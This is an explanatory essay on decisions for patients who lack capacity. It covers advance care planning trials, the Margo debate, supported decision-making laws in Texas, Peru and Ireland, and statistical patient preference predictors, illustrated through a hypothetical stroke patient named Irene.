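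The best result for advance care planning comes from a hospital in Melbourne. Detering, Hancock and colleagues enrolled 309 capable inpatients aged 80 or over (*The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*, 2010). Trained facilitators, mostly nurses, offered half of them a conversation about their goals, encouraged them to name a surrogate, and made sure the paperwork reached the front of the medical record. The conversations took a median of an hour, and families were present for 72% of them.

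Within six months 56 of the patients had died. Doctors had known and followed their wishes in 25 of 29 cases in the planning group and 8 of 27 in the comparison group. Nearly all of the gain came from making wishes known, because doctors followed the wishes they knew in 33 of 36 cases across both groups. Eight of the 27 families in the comparison group had a member with clinically significant symptoms of depression, compared with none in the planning group.

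This is a large effect, but the trial was small and took place at one hospital. Two of the researchers who designed the study judged from the records whether doctors had followed each patient's wishes, and they could probably often tell which patients had had the planning conversation. Of the 23 patients in the planning group who did not die suddenly, 17 took part in the decisions at the end of their lives. The trial therefore shows more about helping old people to express their wishes than about what a document does for patients who can no longer do so.

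It also raises the question of whether planning changes patients' wishes. Before the trial began, 74% of the patients in the planning group told a researcher that they would want life-prolonging treatment. Of the 108 who later recorded wishes or named a surrogate, only three asked for it unconditionally. Another 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome, 39 refused it, and most of the rest left the decision to a doctor or surrogate. The first interview offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know", which explains part of the change. The facilitators also tried to improve patients' understanding of their illness, so some may have changed their minds as the patients in Denver did when they learned the real odds of surviving CPR. But a facilitator's manner can also lead a patient towards refusal, and the trial cannot separate these two effects.

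The ACTION trial tested a similar programme in 23 hospitals in six European countries. *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer* (Korfage, Carreras and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,117 patients with advanced lung or bowel cancer. In hospitals assigned to planning, certified facilitators held scripted conversations with patients and offered each of them a form for recording preferences. These patients had an average of 1.3 conversations, each lasting about an hour and a half.

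After 12 weeks, the patients' emotional state had declined slightly in both groups, and the declines did not differ significantly. Planning also did not affect symptoms, coping or satisfaction. More patients in the planning group saw palliative care specialists (37% against 27%). Two-thirds of patients found the conversations quite or very helpful, but 16% found them quite or very distressing.

A year after joining, only 10% of patients in the planning group had a directive in their hospital file, compared with 3% of the others, which helps explain why little else changed. Korfage and colleagues could not ensure that staff filed the forms or that doctors acted on them, the steps that Detering's team had taken most care over. Recruitment may also have skewed the comparison, because 56% of patients invited in ordinary hospitals joined the trial but only 29% of those invited in planning hospitals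 did.

### Has planning failed?

Three American palliative care specialists, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), argue in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that advance care planning has not worked. They cite a review of 80 earlier reviews, which found no evidence that planning made patients more likely to get care in line with their goals. They also cite five large randomised trials, including ACTION and one with 12,479 nursing home residents. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, use of health care or care in line with their goals.

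Their explanation resembles Fagerlin and Schneider's but has eight steps. It adds, among other steps, that doctors must be able to draw out a patient's wishes, the surrogate must base the decision on them, and the health system must pay for the care the patient wanted. They think real decisions near death are too uncertain and emotional for all eight steps to succeed. Morrison told KFF Health News, "Decades of research demonstrate advance care planning doesn't work."

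They also think planning does harm, because it takes money and attention from other care and because a written directive can replace a conversation that should still take place. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals made treatment decisions from documents without talking to patients or surrogates.

Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a reply, and GeriPal, a podcast on ageing and palliative care, ran a series on the dispute. The guests agreed on a good deal. Defenders commonly say that planning is necessary for good care near death but cannot achieve it alone. This claim is hard to test, because defenders can use it to explain away any trial in which planning had no effect.

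A better defence is that the trials may have measured the wrong outcome. Korfage and colleagues acknowledge that in 2017 an international panel agreed that quality of life is not the most appropriate outcome for judging planning. It would be better to measure whether patients receive the care they want, but researchers have no validated way to do so. Most of the ACTION patients were also still alive at 12 weeks, and planning is meant to help later, when a patient can no longer speak.

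Planning can change a surrogate's decision only if the patient loses capacity and a decision comes up. About 41% of the ACTION patients died within the year. If 30% of them needed someone else to decide, as in the American study of deaths, about 12 in every 100 enrolled patients did. If planning corrected one in five of those decisions, which would be a real achievement, the trial would have had to detect a difference of two or three patients in every 100, and it was far too small to do so.

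This argument helps the defenders less than it may seem. The nursing home trial was large enough to detect fairly small effects on health care use, and it found no meaningful one. A programme that helps two or three people in 100 must also be cheap to be worth running. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an estimate that the Patient Self-Determination Act cost American hospitals over $100 million just to set up. Cheap planning also tends to be poor. When James Tulsky and colleagues recorded experienced doctors discussing directives with their patients, the typical conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for 3.9 of them.

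*Effectiveness of Dyadic Advance Care Planning* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 randomised trials in which patients planned together with a family member. The odds of completing a directive were about seven and a half times as high with planning, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 41. Patients and relatives were also more likely to raise the subject with doctors. The reviewers conclude only that planning "may improve" agreement between patients and relatives. These findings do not show that more patients got the treatment they wanted.

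The two sides are closest on what patients should do. Fagerlin and Schneider, and Morrison and colleagues, all recommend naming a surrogate in advance. Fagerlin and Schneider argue that a surrogate knows the patient's actual illness and options when the time comes, which the patient cannot know beforehand. Naming one is also a short, familiar task. It does not improve predictions, since surrogates whom patients choose are no more accurate than those the law assigns. But it would have helped Irene more than any list of treatments, because her children are deadlocked with one vote each. It would have given one of them the authority to decide, even if that person still had to guess.

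### A directive as a decision

Trials measure a directive's value as information about the patient's wishes, which is useful if doctors receive it and it is still accurate. If Buchanan and Brock are right that writing a directive is itself a decision, these measurements leave out part of its value. On their view, if Irene had signed a refusal of long-term ventilation, evidence that she might have changed her mind would count for much less, just as a son cannot overturn his mother's will by showing that she would probably have rewritten it.

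Funer and Hempeler argue that care planning should take priority over predicting patients' choices by computer, and they rely on both the authority of a directive and its value as evidence. A directive that is 20 years old may be poor evidence of what the patient would now want, but it still has authority as her decision.

If a directive has authority because it resembles informed consent, one signed in ignorance has less of that authority. Fagerlin and Schneider point out that doctors are supposed to get informed consent even for a flu jab, yet people sign living wills without speaking to a doctor. One defence of these directives is that doctors must also obey a capable patient who refuses treatment without wanting to hear the details. But that patient can change her mind the next morning, while someone who has lost capacity may have no accepted way to take back her directive, even if she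 now behaves as though she would like to.

### Margo

Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, got to know a woman called Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and did not seem to remember people's names. He described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion*, Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asked whether her doctors should let her die if she now needed it.

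Dworkin thought they should. As Carter (2022) sets out his argument in *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity*, Dworkin held that we respect people's choices in order to protect their ability to shape a life according to their own character and convictions. He rejected the view that we do so because people know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they know it is bad for them. Margo has lost the ability to shape her life in this way, and she last used it on this question when she signed the directive.

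Dworkin reached the same conclusion by considering Margo's interests. She enjoys her days, but he gave priority to her critical interests, which concern her life as a whole. She can no longer form a view about those, so her earlier view stands, and keeping her alive would go against her interests as well as her choice.

Rebecca Dresser objected that many people do not live like this. They take life a day at a time and could not clearly separate their enjoyments from their critical projects. She also pointed out that when Margo signed, she did not know what living with dementia would be like or what treatments would exist. If Dresser is right, the directive is a healthy woman's guess about a life she had never experienced, like the one Irene made after visiting her friend.

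Dworkin has an answer to the point about ignorance. Margo might have known that she could be happy with dementia and still not have wanted her life to end that way. Some people dread becoming contented strangers to their families more than they dread suffering, so evidence that they would be happy does not show that their wishes rest on a mistake.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed a different part of the argument. She held that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not just want them. Someone who values a thing thinks they are right to care about it, ties their self-respect to it, and finds it important for more than how it feels. If so, these patients still have a view of their critical interests, even if they need help to act on it. Her account fits a patient who is proud of helping other people, but it is less clear that it covers Margo, since Firlik mostly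 described her enjoyment.

Carter thinks Dworkin could reply that values formed under dementia are no more genuine than those formed under a hallucinogenic drug. She therefore rejects his idea that a person's true self lies in a consistent life story. At 18 she was certain her life would be incomplete without a career in music, but she later gave up that ambition without betraying herself. She considers a preference authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo cannot reflect, so someone must do it for her by imagining the present Margo with the ability to reflect. Carter concludes that this imagined Margo would endorse her contentment and reject the directive, so doctors should treat the real Margo.

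The weak point of Carter's test is that a Margo who could reflect might again care about her life as a whole and be appalled. Carter replies that nobody should credit Margo with concerns she shows no sign of having now. But the test then leaves out the concern that led Margo to write the directive, so its result is unsurprising. Broström and colleagues' complaint about substituted judgment applies here too, because the answer depends on which Margo the surrogate imagines.

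Carter would keep directives and let a surrogate override one only where the patient's settled attitudes have changed, so the reasons behind a directive matter. If Margo refused CPR only because she dreaded dementia, Carter would set the refusal aside. If she refused because CPR is violent and seldom works on frail people, it should stand, since nothing suggests that she minds pain any less now. Most forms require little writing and so do not record reasons. The form in the ACTION trial was better in this respect because it had open sections for a patient's hopes, worries and beliefs.

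Suppose Irene had written "Don't let me end up like that" in a directive and mentioned her friend who no longer knew her own family. While Irene is unconscious, Carter and Dworkin would both follow the directive if it applied, because she has shown no change of attitude. They would disagree only if the doctors kept her alive and she woke up confused, unable to name her children, and happy to see them. Waiting for a clearer prognosis, which otherwise seems cautious, could therefore leave Claire and Martin with a mother who enjoys the life she had asked them to prevent.

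## Helping the person decide instead of deciding for them

Suppose Irene wakes in her second week in hospital. She can say only a few words and tires quickly, but she squeezes Claire's hand and shakes her head when a nurse holds up the wrong blanket. Her doctors want to know whether to put a permanent feeding tube into her stomach. Under the rules described so far, a clinician would assess her capacity, and if she lacked it, her children would decide for her. Advocates of supported decision-making, which means helping a person make her own decision, would first find out what Irene can decide with help.

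### How support works

The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) sets out a standard form for such an arrangement. The person names a supporter and marks the areas of life in which she wants help. The supporter may help her to obtain relevant information, including medical records, to understand her options, and to tell other people what she has decided. The form includes the line "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me."

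Irene might choose Claire by pointing to her. Claire would ask the speech therapist whether Irene is likely to swallow normally again and what living with the tube involves. In the morning, when her mother is most alert, she would explain this in short sentences, with a photograph of the tube. She would then help Irene weigh the choice, perhaps by reminding her how much she enjoys eating with friends and that doctors can remove the tube if she recovers. Irene could answer by pointing to a card. Claire would ask again that afternoon with the question reversed, in case her mother was only agreeing with whatever she was asked, and would then tell the doctor. The decision would be Irene's even if Claire thought it a mistake.

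A supporter can ask the patient, whereas a surrogate in Claire's place would have to predict the answer, and relatives predict wrongly about a third of the time. Good support may also let a patient pass a capacity test that she would otherwise fail, and English law requires all practicable help before anyone finds a person unable to decide. Support used in these ways is compatible with the usual rules, but its most prominent advocates want it to replace them.

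### Article 12

Supported decision-making began in Canada, where a disability association published the first principles for it in 1992, according to *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021). It entered international law through Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006. Under the article, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else in every area of life. States must give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards against abuse.

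Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. In most countries, a person who lacks decision-making capacity for a particular decision also loses the legal power to make it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN's disability rights treaty, rejected this link in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It held that states may not remove legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because a person's decisions turn out badly, or because she fails the usual test of understanding and weighing information.

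The Committee objects that assessors apply that test to disabled people in a discriminatory way. This is a serious charge, because a healthy adult can refuse surgery on a whim without anyone examining how he reasons. The Committee also objects that the test presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. This second objection is also a problem for the Committee's own approach, because anyone who interprets what a confused person wants has to make a similar judgment.

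The Committee therefore wants states to abolish guardianship, and says that offering support alongside it is not enough. It says support must be available to everyone, however much they need, at little or no cost, and that people must be free to refuse it. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, decisions must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests. General comments interpret the treaty and do not bind states, but the Committee has not softened its view. In recommendations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it urged North Korea to abolish all forms of substituted decision-making.

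### Texas, Peru and Ireland

Legislators have adopted the idea in very different strengths.

| Law | Who can have support | What remains of deciding for others |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2015 | Disabled adults not considered incapacitated | Guardianship, which ends the support agreement |
| Peru, 2018 | Any adult | Restrictions for some groups, including people in a coma who have no designated supporter |
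| Ireland, 2015, in force since 2023 | Adults who lack capacity or may soon lack it | Court-appointed representatives, as a last resort |

The Texas law is the most cautious. It covers only people whom the courts would not place under guardianship, so Irene might well be too impaired to use it. Its main practical effect is on third parties, who must rely on the agreement if they receive a copy and are protected from liability when they do so in good faith.

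Peru went much further. Its decree of September 2018 abolished guardianship for people with disabilities and let them choose their own supports, which EUROsociAL, a European cooperation programme, describes as help with communicating, understanding legal acts and expressing one's wishes. But *Legal Capacity in Peruvian Law* examines 34 rulings made under the decree and argues that substitute decision-making remains the norm. Colombia's Congress passed a similar law, *Ley 1996 de 2019*, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2021 against a challenge to the procedure used to adopt it.

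Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act ended wardship for adults, a system dating from 1871 in which a judge took control of the affairs of people "of unsound mind". The Act offers three levels of help. An assistant gathers and explains information. A co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person, and both must agree, as PG McMahon's *Navigating Capacity Applications* explains. A court-appointed representative decides for the person, but must follow the person's will and preferences as far as practicable.

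Ireland had 2,173 adult wards in April 2023, and judges had discharged only 250 by the end of November 2025, according to the National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026). Judges gave 195 of the 250 (78%) a representative and 22 (9%) a co-decision-maker, and the other 33 (13%) left with no formal support. So most people leaving the old system still have someone else deciding for them, though by a different rule.

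The Authority's researchers watched 66 hearings, at which judges discharged 59 people. Eight of the 59 could make decisions with a co-decision-maker's help, but five of those eight got a representative because no suitable person was willing or able to be their co-decision-maker. The Act provides a panel of professional representatives but no panel of professional co-decision-makers. So although the law prefers support, an isolated person may get a representative she does not need.

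The pattern extends beyond former wards. *Capacity for change* (Hynes, 2026) counts 171 co-decision-making and 194 assistance arrangements registered by the end of 2025, while the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* gives more than 2,000 representation orders. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because families can help informally without registering anything, and the people who reach a court probably need more help than most. Still, the Act has not made substitution rare. About 1,400 wards were still waiting in March 2026, and judges can now extend individual deadlines until 25 October 2027 at the latest, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026).

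### How thin the evidence is

Vásquez Encalada and colleagues reviewed three South American pilots, with 23 participants in Colombia, 20 in Peru and 16 in Argentina. About half had intellectual disabilities and the rest had psychosocial disabilities, which are linked to mental ill health. In Bogotá, each person had five sessions of about two and a half hours and made a map of people who could help and a booklet of goals and preferences. Families were trained as supporters.

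The evaluators reported that some Colombian participants became more willing to speak up and that families changed how they helped. In Peru, eight of the ten people with intellectual disabilities completed a life plan, and most were satisfied, but they struggled to reach their goals because they lacked effective support. The pilots had no comparison groups, so it is unclear whether these people would have gained confidence anyway. Many Argentine participants discussed decisions about treatment, independent living and property, but decisions with legal consequences were limited in Peru, and the Colombian report did not address them. None of the three projects included anyone with higher support needs. Vásquez Encalada and colleagues concede that the evaluations are too small to establish which elements work. The lead author belongs to SODIS, the disability organisation that helped run the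 Peruvian pilot.

Evidence about medical decisions is weaker still. *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making* describes a search that found no studies of whether supported health care decisions work for young people with neurodevelopmental disabilities. The one related study evaluated an online tool by asking six professionals and no young people. In mental health care, *Supported decision-making interventions in mental healthcare* (Francis, Johnson and Wilson, 2024) finds that professionals widely endorse involving patients but that practice has lagged. Researchers know more about everyday choices. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 81 papers on such choices by adults with intellectual disabilities.

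One difficulty is choosing what to measure. Researchers can compare a surrogate's prediction with the patient's answer, but when patients decide for themselves, there is no separate answer to use for comparison. Researchers could test whether more patients pass a capacity assessment when they have help, or whether they give the same answer a week later. The Irish researchers wanted to learn how the new system had changed people's lives, but only five of the people they interviewed had completed their discharge. They spoke of freedom, but also of fear at having to decide for themselves.

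### When the person cannot take part

On the sixth day, Irene is still in a coma and cannot choose a supporter. The Committee would have her children look for the best interpretation of her will and preferences. They are nearly doing that already, using the remark in the car and the months of chemotherapy as evidence. The change would matter more for an unconscious stranger with no known relatives. American doctors would fall back on what a reasonable person would want. The Committee rules out best interests for adults, and its own standard requires evidence of the person's wishes, which the stranger's doctors may not have.

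Skowron's *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* (2019) notes that the Committee gave little guidance on what the phrase means. He argues that the best interpretation need not be the one true account of what a person wants, partly because interpreting people can change them. In his view, interpreters should be accountable both to the truth about the person and to the specific rights in the Convention. This gives doctors some guidance in treating the stranger, who has rights to life and health whatever her values were. It also brings back considerations much like best interests.

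Critics conclude that some substitution is unavoidable, because whoever interprets an unconscious patient's will is in practice deciding for her. A defender of the Committee can reply that an interpreter must follow the patient's will, not his own view of her good. But American surrogates using substituted judgment are already under that restriction, so for unconscious patients much of the dispute is about what to call the arrangement. Even Peru's reformers kept an exception for people in a coma without a designated supporter, though a judge must explore possible supports, according to SODIS. In Ireland, a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from a patient without capacity goes to the High Court, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*.

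### When the person refuses

Severe psychosis is harder because the patient can speak and is saying no. Suppose a man believes the nurses are poisoning him, and refuses food and antipsychotic drugs. Supporters might bring a friend he trusts, let him open sealed food himself, or find him somewhere quieter than a ward. If the hospital uses force first, it won't find out whether these steps would have been enough. If he still refuses, the Committee holds that nobody may treat him against his will, even in a crisis. It also says evidence shows that forced treatment is ineffective, but cites no studies.

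Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists argued in 2015 that this position could lead such patients to lose their health, their liberty and even their lives. Their case is strongest when a patient refuses treatment because of a false belief that no explanation can change. The Committee's best answer is that people without a diagnosis also refuse treatment because of such beliefs, and doctors do not override them. This shows that the law is inconsistent, but testing everyone's understanding would fix that just as testing no one's would.

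California moved in the opposite direction from Ireland, widening the grounds for putting severely mentally ill people under a conservator, who can decide for them. Kendall and Wiener (2026), in *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment*, report that few additional people have received long-term care as a result. In both places, practice has changed less than legislators intended.

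Planning ahead can settle some of these cases. The Committee would let the man write instructions while he is well and choose when they take effect, say after three nights without sleep. No one would have to find that he lacks capacity first. But the Committee describes such plans as a guide for times when a person may be unable to communicate, and it does not explain what to do if he asked for treatment in writing and is now shouting that he refuses it.

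The phrase "will and preferences" obscures this conflict by treating the two as a pair. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed separating them. He defines a person's will as her deeply held and fairly stable values, and her preferences as what she is inclined to choose now. When the two diverge, he argues, the will should normally prevail. The man would then get the treatment he asked for, and the patient who was ashamed of his fear of needles would get his antibiotics. But Margo, who contentedly paints the same picture every day, might lose her treatment because of an old directive.

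Szmukler's distinction also requires someone to judge which of a person's wishes represents her will, and that judgment looks much like the capacity assessment the Committee wanted to abolish. An advocate of following present preferences can answer that the person as she is now will undergo the treatment and has a right to make mistakes. Hynes describes Irish law as requiring decision-makers to give effect to both "past and present will and preferences" where practicable, without specifying which to follow when they conflict.

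### Undue influence

A supporter has no legal power to decide, but may have a lot of influence over the person in practice. The Committee defines undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the two people. It wants others to be able to challenge a supporter who is not following the person's will. Texas requires supporters to act loyally and without self-interest. Anyone who knows about the support agreement and suspects abuse must report it, and the agreement ends if the state's protective services find abuse.

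These safeguards are aimed at bad supporters, but loving ones can distort a decision too. The young man with cancer in Shapiro's study seems to have asked for aggressive treatment because he was afraid of letting his parents down, though nobody had threatened or deceived him. Supporters also have to describe the odds in some way, and the evidence on how people respond to survival and death rates suggests that any wording may tilt the answer.

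Supporters' influence is also harder to detect than a surrogate's. If Claire decides for her mother, Martin knows whose decision to challenge. If Claire steers her mother, the result counts as Irene's own choice, and a law like Texas's protects a doctor who relies on it in good faith. One reply is that deciding for people doesn't guarantee against abuse either. Vásquez Encalada and colleagues cite accounts of guardians who exploited the people in their care or ignored their explicit wishes. Another is that a healthy woman's decision still counts when her husband talked her into it.

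Claire already thinks her mother would not want to live like this, and she would choose the photograph of the feeding tube. Irene could also ask Martin to help. He would have his own slant, but each would notice what the other left out.

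## Predicting a patient's choice from population data

While Irene is in a coma, nobody can help her decide, and her children disagree about what she would want. Her doctors could instead consider what other people like her would want after such a stroke. A patient preference predictor (PPP) is an algorithm that estimates how likely a patient is to want a treatment by combining facts about her and her illness with what many other people have said they would want.

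### From a survey to a probability

Shalowitz and colleagues described the idea in 2007, using the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts into a computer, which estimates from the preferences of similar people whether he would want antibiotics. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in that condition, he probably would too. Data that detailed did not exist, so the researchers could test only a crude rule that gives the same answer for everyone with the same prognosis.

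Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned to collect the data by surveying a representative sample of adults in a region, asking each 110 to 130 questions. About 83 are about the respondent, such as their age, income, religion, mood, attitude to death, and contact with people who have lost capacity. Six are about general goals, such as whether to prolong life at the cost of its quality. The rest ask which treatments the respondent would want in 10 to 20 imagined situations, and how strongly.

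Older questionnaires often named an illness and a treatment, such as Alzheimer's disease and gallbladder surgery, and left people to imagine the outcome. Rid and Wendler's survey would instead describe how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment is, what condition it might leave her in, how likely each outcome is, and how long it would last. These features combine in millions of ways, so the survey would focus on the situations that doctors meet most often and find hardest.

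Recruitment is a problem because people who dislike thinking about incapacity may refuse to take part in the survey. They are also the least likely to leave instructions, so a survey that missed them would be least reliable for patients without instructions, who most need its predictions.

The next step is to fit a statistical model to the answers. Rid and Wendler leave the choice of method open, but logistic regression is a standard one for yes-or-no questions:

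p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

*p* is the probability that the patient would want treatment, and *e* is a constant of about 2.718. Each *x* is a fact about the patient or her situation, and each *b* is the weight the model gives it. Fitting the model finds the weights that make the survey answers most probable. *p* is 50% when *z* is zero and rises as *z* increases.

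The weights for Irene in this table are invented.

| Fact | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| Burdensome treatment, probably a poor outcome, small chance of a better one | −1.2 |
| Woman | −0.3 |
| Aged 72 | −0.2 |
| Has been through long and hard treatment before | +0.6 |
| Was close to someone who lost capacity | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **−1.5** |

The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%, so the model predicts an 82% chance that Irene would refuse. It accounts for her having had chemotherapy and a friend with dementia, but not for her being glad she had the chemotherapy or for what she told Claire in the car.

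The decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability. By the earlier reasoning about standards of proof, an 82% chance that the patient would refuse the ventilator favours stopping it only if wrongly stopping is less than about four and a half times as bad as wrongly continuing. Claire and Martin could both accept the 82% figure and still disagree about how the two mistakes compare.

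The result also depends heavily on how the doctors describe the prognosis. If they called the chance of a better recovery "fair" instead of "small", the first entry might be +0.6, which would bring the total to +0.3 and the probability to 57%. The model would then predict that Irene wanted treatment. Rid and Wendler treat the burden and likely outcome of treatment as the strongest predictors of what people want, and they concede that doctors will sometimes be unsure which category fits.

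Rules based on what most people choose have the same difficulty. Shalowitz's rule predicts that Irene would want the ventilator if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. But *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, an analysis of a Swiss survey of people aged 58 and over, found that 92.2% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Irene may well have both the small chance and the high risk, and in that case the predictions conflict because the first depends on her best possible outcome and the second on a likely bad one.

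### Whether personal facts improve the guess

When Rid and Wendler wrote, the case for a patient preference predictor (PPP) was indirect. Smucker and colleagues and Houts and colleagues had found that a rule using no personal information about the patient could predict the patient's choices as accurately as a spouse or child. Rid and Wendler reasoned that a model that also used age, sex, religion and experience should be more accurate than the spouse or child.

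Smucker's team had tried something like this, but adding age, education and other characteristics to their model did not improve its predictions. Rid and Wendler attributed this to the patients being too similar for the model to learn much from their differences. All were over 65, about 90% were white, and roughly 70% were married and 70% Protestant. This explanation is reasonable, but it needed testing on a more varied population.

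They also cite comparisons between statistical formulas and expert judgment in many other fields. The formulas did better in 60% of comparisons and equally well in the other 40%. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for relatives, because a daughter who has known the patient for 40 years is in a very different position from an expert reading a file.

### The Swiss predictor

Georg Starke and colleagues in Switzerland and Germany published the first working PPP based on machine learning in 2025. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises the study. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a large study of people over 50. They predicted only whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

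The researchers trained three models for different uses. The simplest used only demographic data, the clinical model used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and the personalised model used richer information about the person's preferences. They tested the models by fivefold cross-validation, splitting the participants into five groups, training a model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had served as the test.

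All three models, including the one that used only demographic facts, predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so about three predictions in ten were wrong even with richer information.

The best model can also be compared with always predicting the majority choice. Two other analyses of the Swiss survey, using slightly different samples, found that 58.6% and 65.2% of people wanted CPR. Someone who always predicted "yes" would be right about that often, so the best model gained between about 5 and 12 correct predictions in every 100. That is an improvement, and Smucker's team had found none, but it is much smaller than the word "personalised" may suggest.

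The model's lead over partners is harder to judge. In Meier and colleagues' Swiss study, 27.3% of partners guessed wrongly about CPR, slightly below the best model's error rate of 29.4%. The model's advantage may therefore depend partly on whether researchers count unsure partners as wrong.

People's beliefs about CPR seem to matter a great deal to whether they want it. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, the source of the 65.2% figure, reports that only 9.3% of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points less likely to want CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health differences. If knowledge explains the whole gap, only about half of a well-informed population would want CPR, and there would be no clear majority preference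 on which to base a prediction.

The correlation could have other causes, but some Denver patients changed their answers after hearing the odds, which suggests that knowledge explains at least part of it. A model trained on the Swiss answers therefore learns to reproduce choices that often rest on a mistake, and it scores as more accurate when it does. Rid and Wendler wanted to inform their survey's respondents and correct for common biases before recording their preferences. This would bring the predictions closer to informed wishes, but it would also make the survey slower and more expensive.

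Irene's doctors could not simply use the Swiss model, because it predicts choices about CPR, a single emergency measure, and they are considering months of ventilation and tube feeding. A more elaborate model would not necessarily help either, because most people give the same answer to a question like hers. Models have more room to improve predictions on questions that divide people, such as CPR.

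### Facts that are easy to get and facts that matter

*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) suggests which information is worth collecting. It reviews 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their pain, movement or quality of life after a medical event, most often joint or spinal surgery. Nearly all the models used demographic data, and 52 studies also used ratings the patients had given beforehand. In studies that measured each input's importance, those earlier ratings were the most useful.

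Overall, the models performed poorly to moderately. The median of the best scores was 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 24 of the studies checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 18 of every 100 patients given an 18% probability had the predicted outcome. A family using a patient preference predictor (PPP) would need that check more than a high accuracy score, because they have to weigh the probability itself.

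The reviewers think a PPP is essentially a prediction of this kind, because doctors who knew how a patient would rate her life after a treatment would know whether she would want it. But a patient may rate her life as good after a treatment she would have refused. Irene might adapt to a wheelchair and be glad of her life a year from now, even though she would have refused the ventilator on the morning of her stroke. A devout Jehovah's Witness might recover fully after a transfusion he would never have accepted.

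Their finding about inputs is still hard to apply in practice. A doctor can read Irene's age and sex from her chart, but facts about her attitudes would have to come from Claire and Martin. Rid and Wendler warn that relatives may not know things like how much a patient feared suffering, and may project their own religious feeling onto her. If so, the errors that make surrogates inaccurate would also affect the computer's prediction, through the answers they give it.

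### Three ways to use a prediction

According to Funer and Hempeler's summary, Rid and Wendler proposed three possible roles for a PPP. It could be a discussion aid for doctors and surrogates. It could set a weak default, which doctors would follow unless the surrogate objected. Or it could set a strong default, which they would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think the predicted choice contradicted the patient's values.

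With a discussion aid, Irene's doctor would tell Claire and Martin that about four in five people like their mother would refuse. Under a weak default, the doctors would plan to stop the ventilator, Martin would object, and the dispute would continue. Under a strong default, Martin would have to show that stopping went against his mother's values, and the chemotherapy might or might not be enough evidence. So only the strong default would be likely to end the dispute, by giving a statistical estimate more authority than her son.

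Shalowitz and colleagues also considered letting the prediction replace the surrogate, or letting people choose between the two in an advance directive. The second option would rest on the patient's own authority, but would apply only to the minority who write directives. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to let an algorithm decide when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. These patients have the most to gain from a prediction, but may have nobody who can supply the facts needed to make one.

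Rid and Wendler hope that a prediction would ease the strain on surrogates, but it could also add to it. A daughter who was sure of her mother's wishes might learn that the model predicted a different choice, or that there was, say, an 18% chance she was wrong. Rid and Wendler recommend a controlled trial to compare different ways of using the predictions.

They also worry that a hospital manager could manipulate the tool to empty a bed and present the result as the patient's wish. To prevent this, they propose that an independent non-profit run the tool and offer a public online version where families could enter the patient's details themselves. They estimate that development would cost several tens of millions of dollars at most, and that the tool would need new surveys every five to ten years.

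### Whether people want it

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Wendler, Wesley and colleagues, 2016), most of the patients surveyed supported using a PPP if it made surrogates more accurate. Frey and colleagues found that people ranked a statistical rule last among six ways of deciding, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Wendler's result. Frey's participants were choosing a method to make the decision, while Wendler's were considering an aid for a surrogate and could assume that it worked.

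In *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, many of those who wanted relatives to decide said their loved ones knew what treatment they would want. These people might welcome a patient preference predictor (PPP) once they learned how often relatives are wrong. Even without being told this, 33.9% of respondents who had not named a surrogate wanted their doctors to decide.

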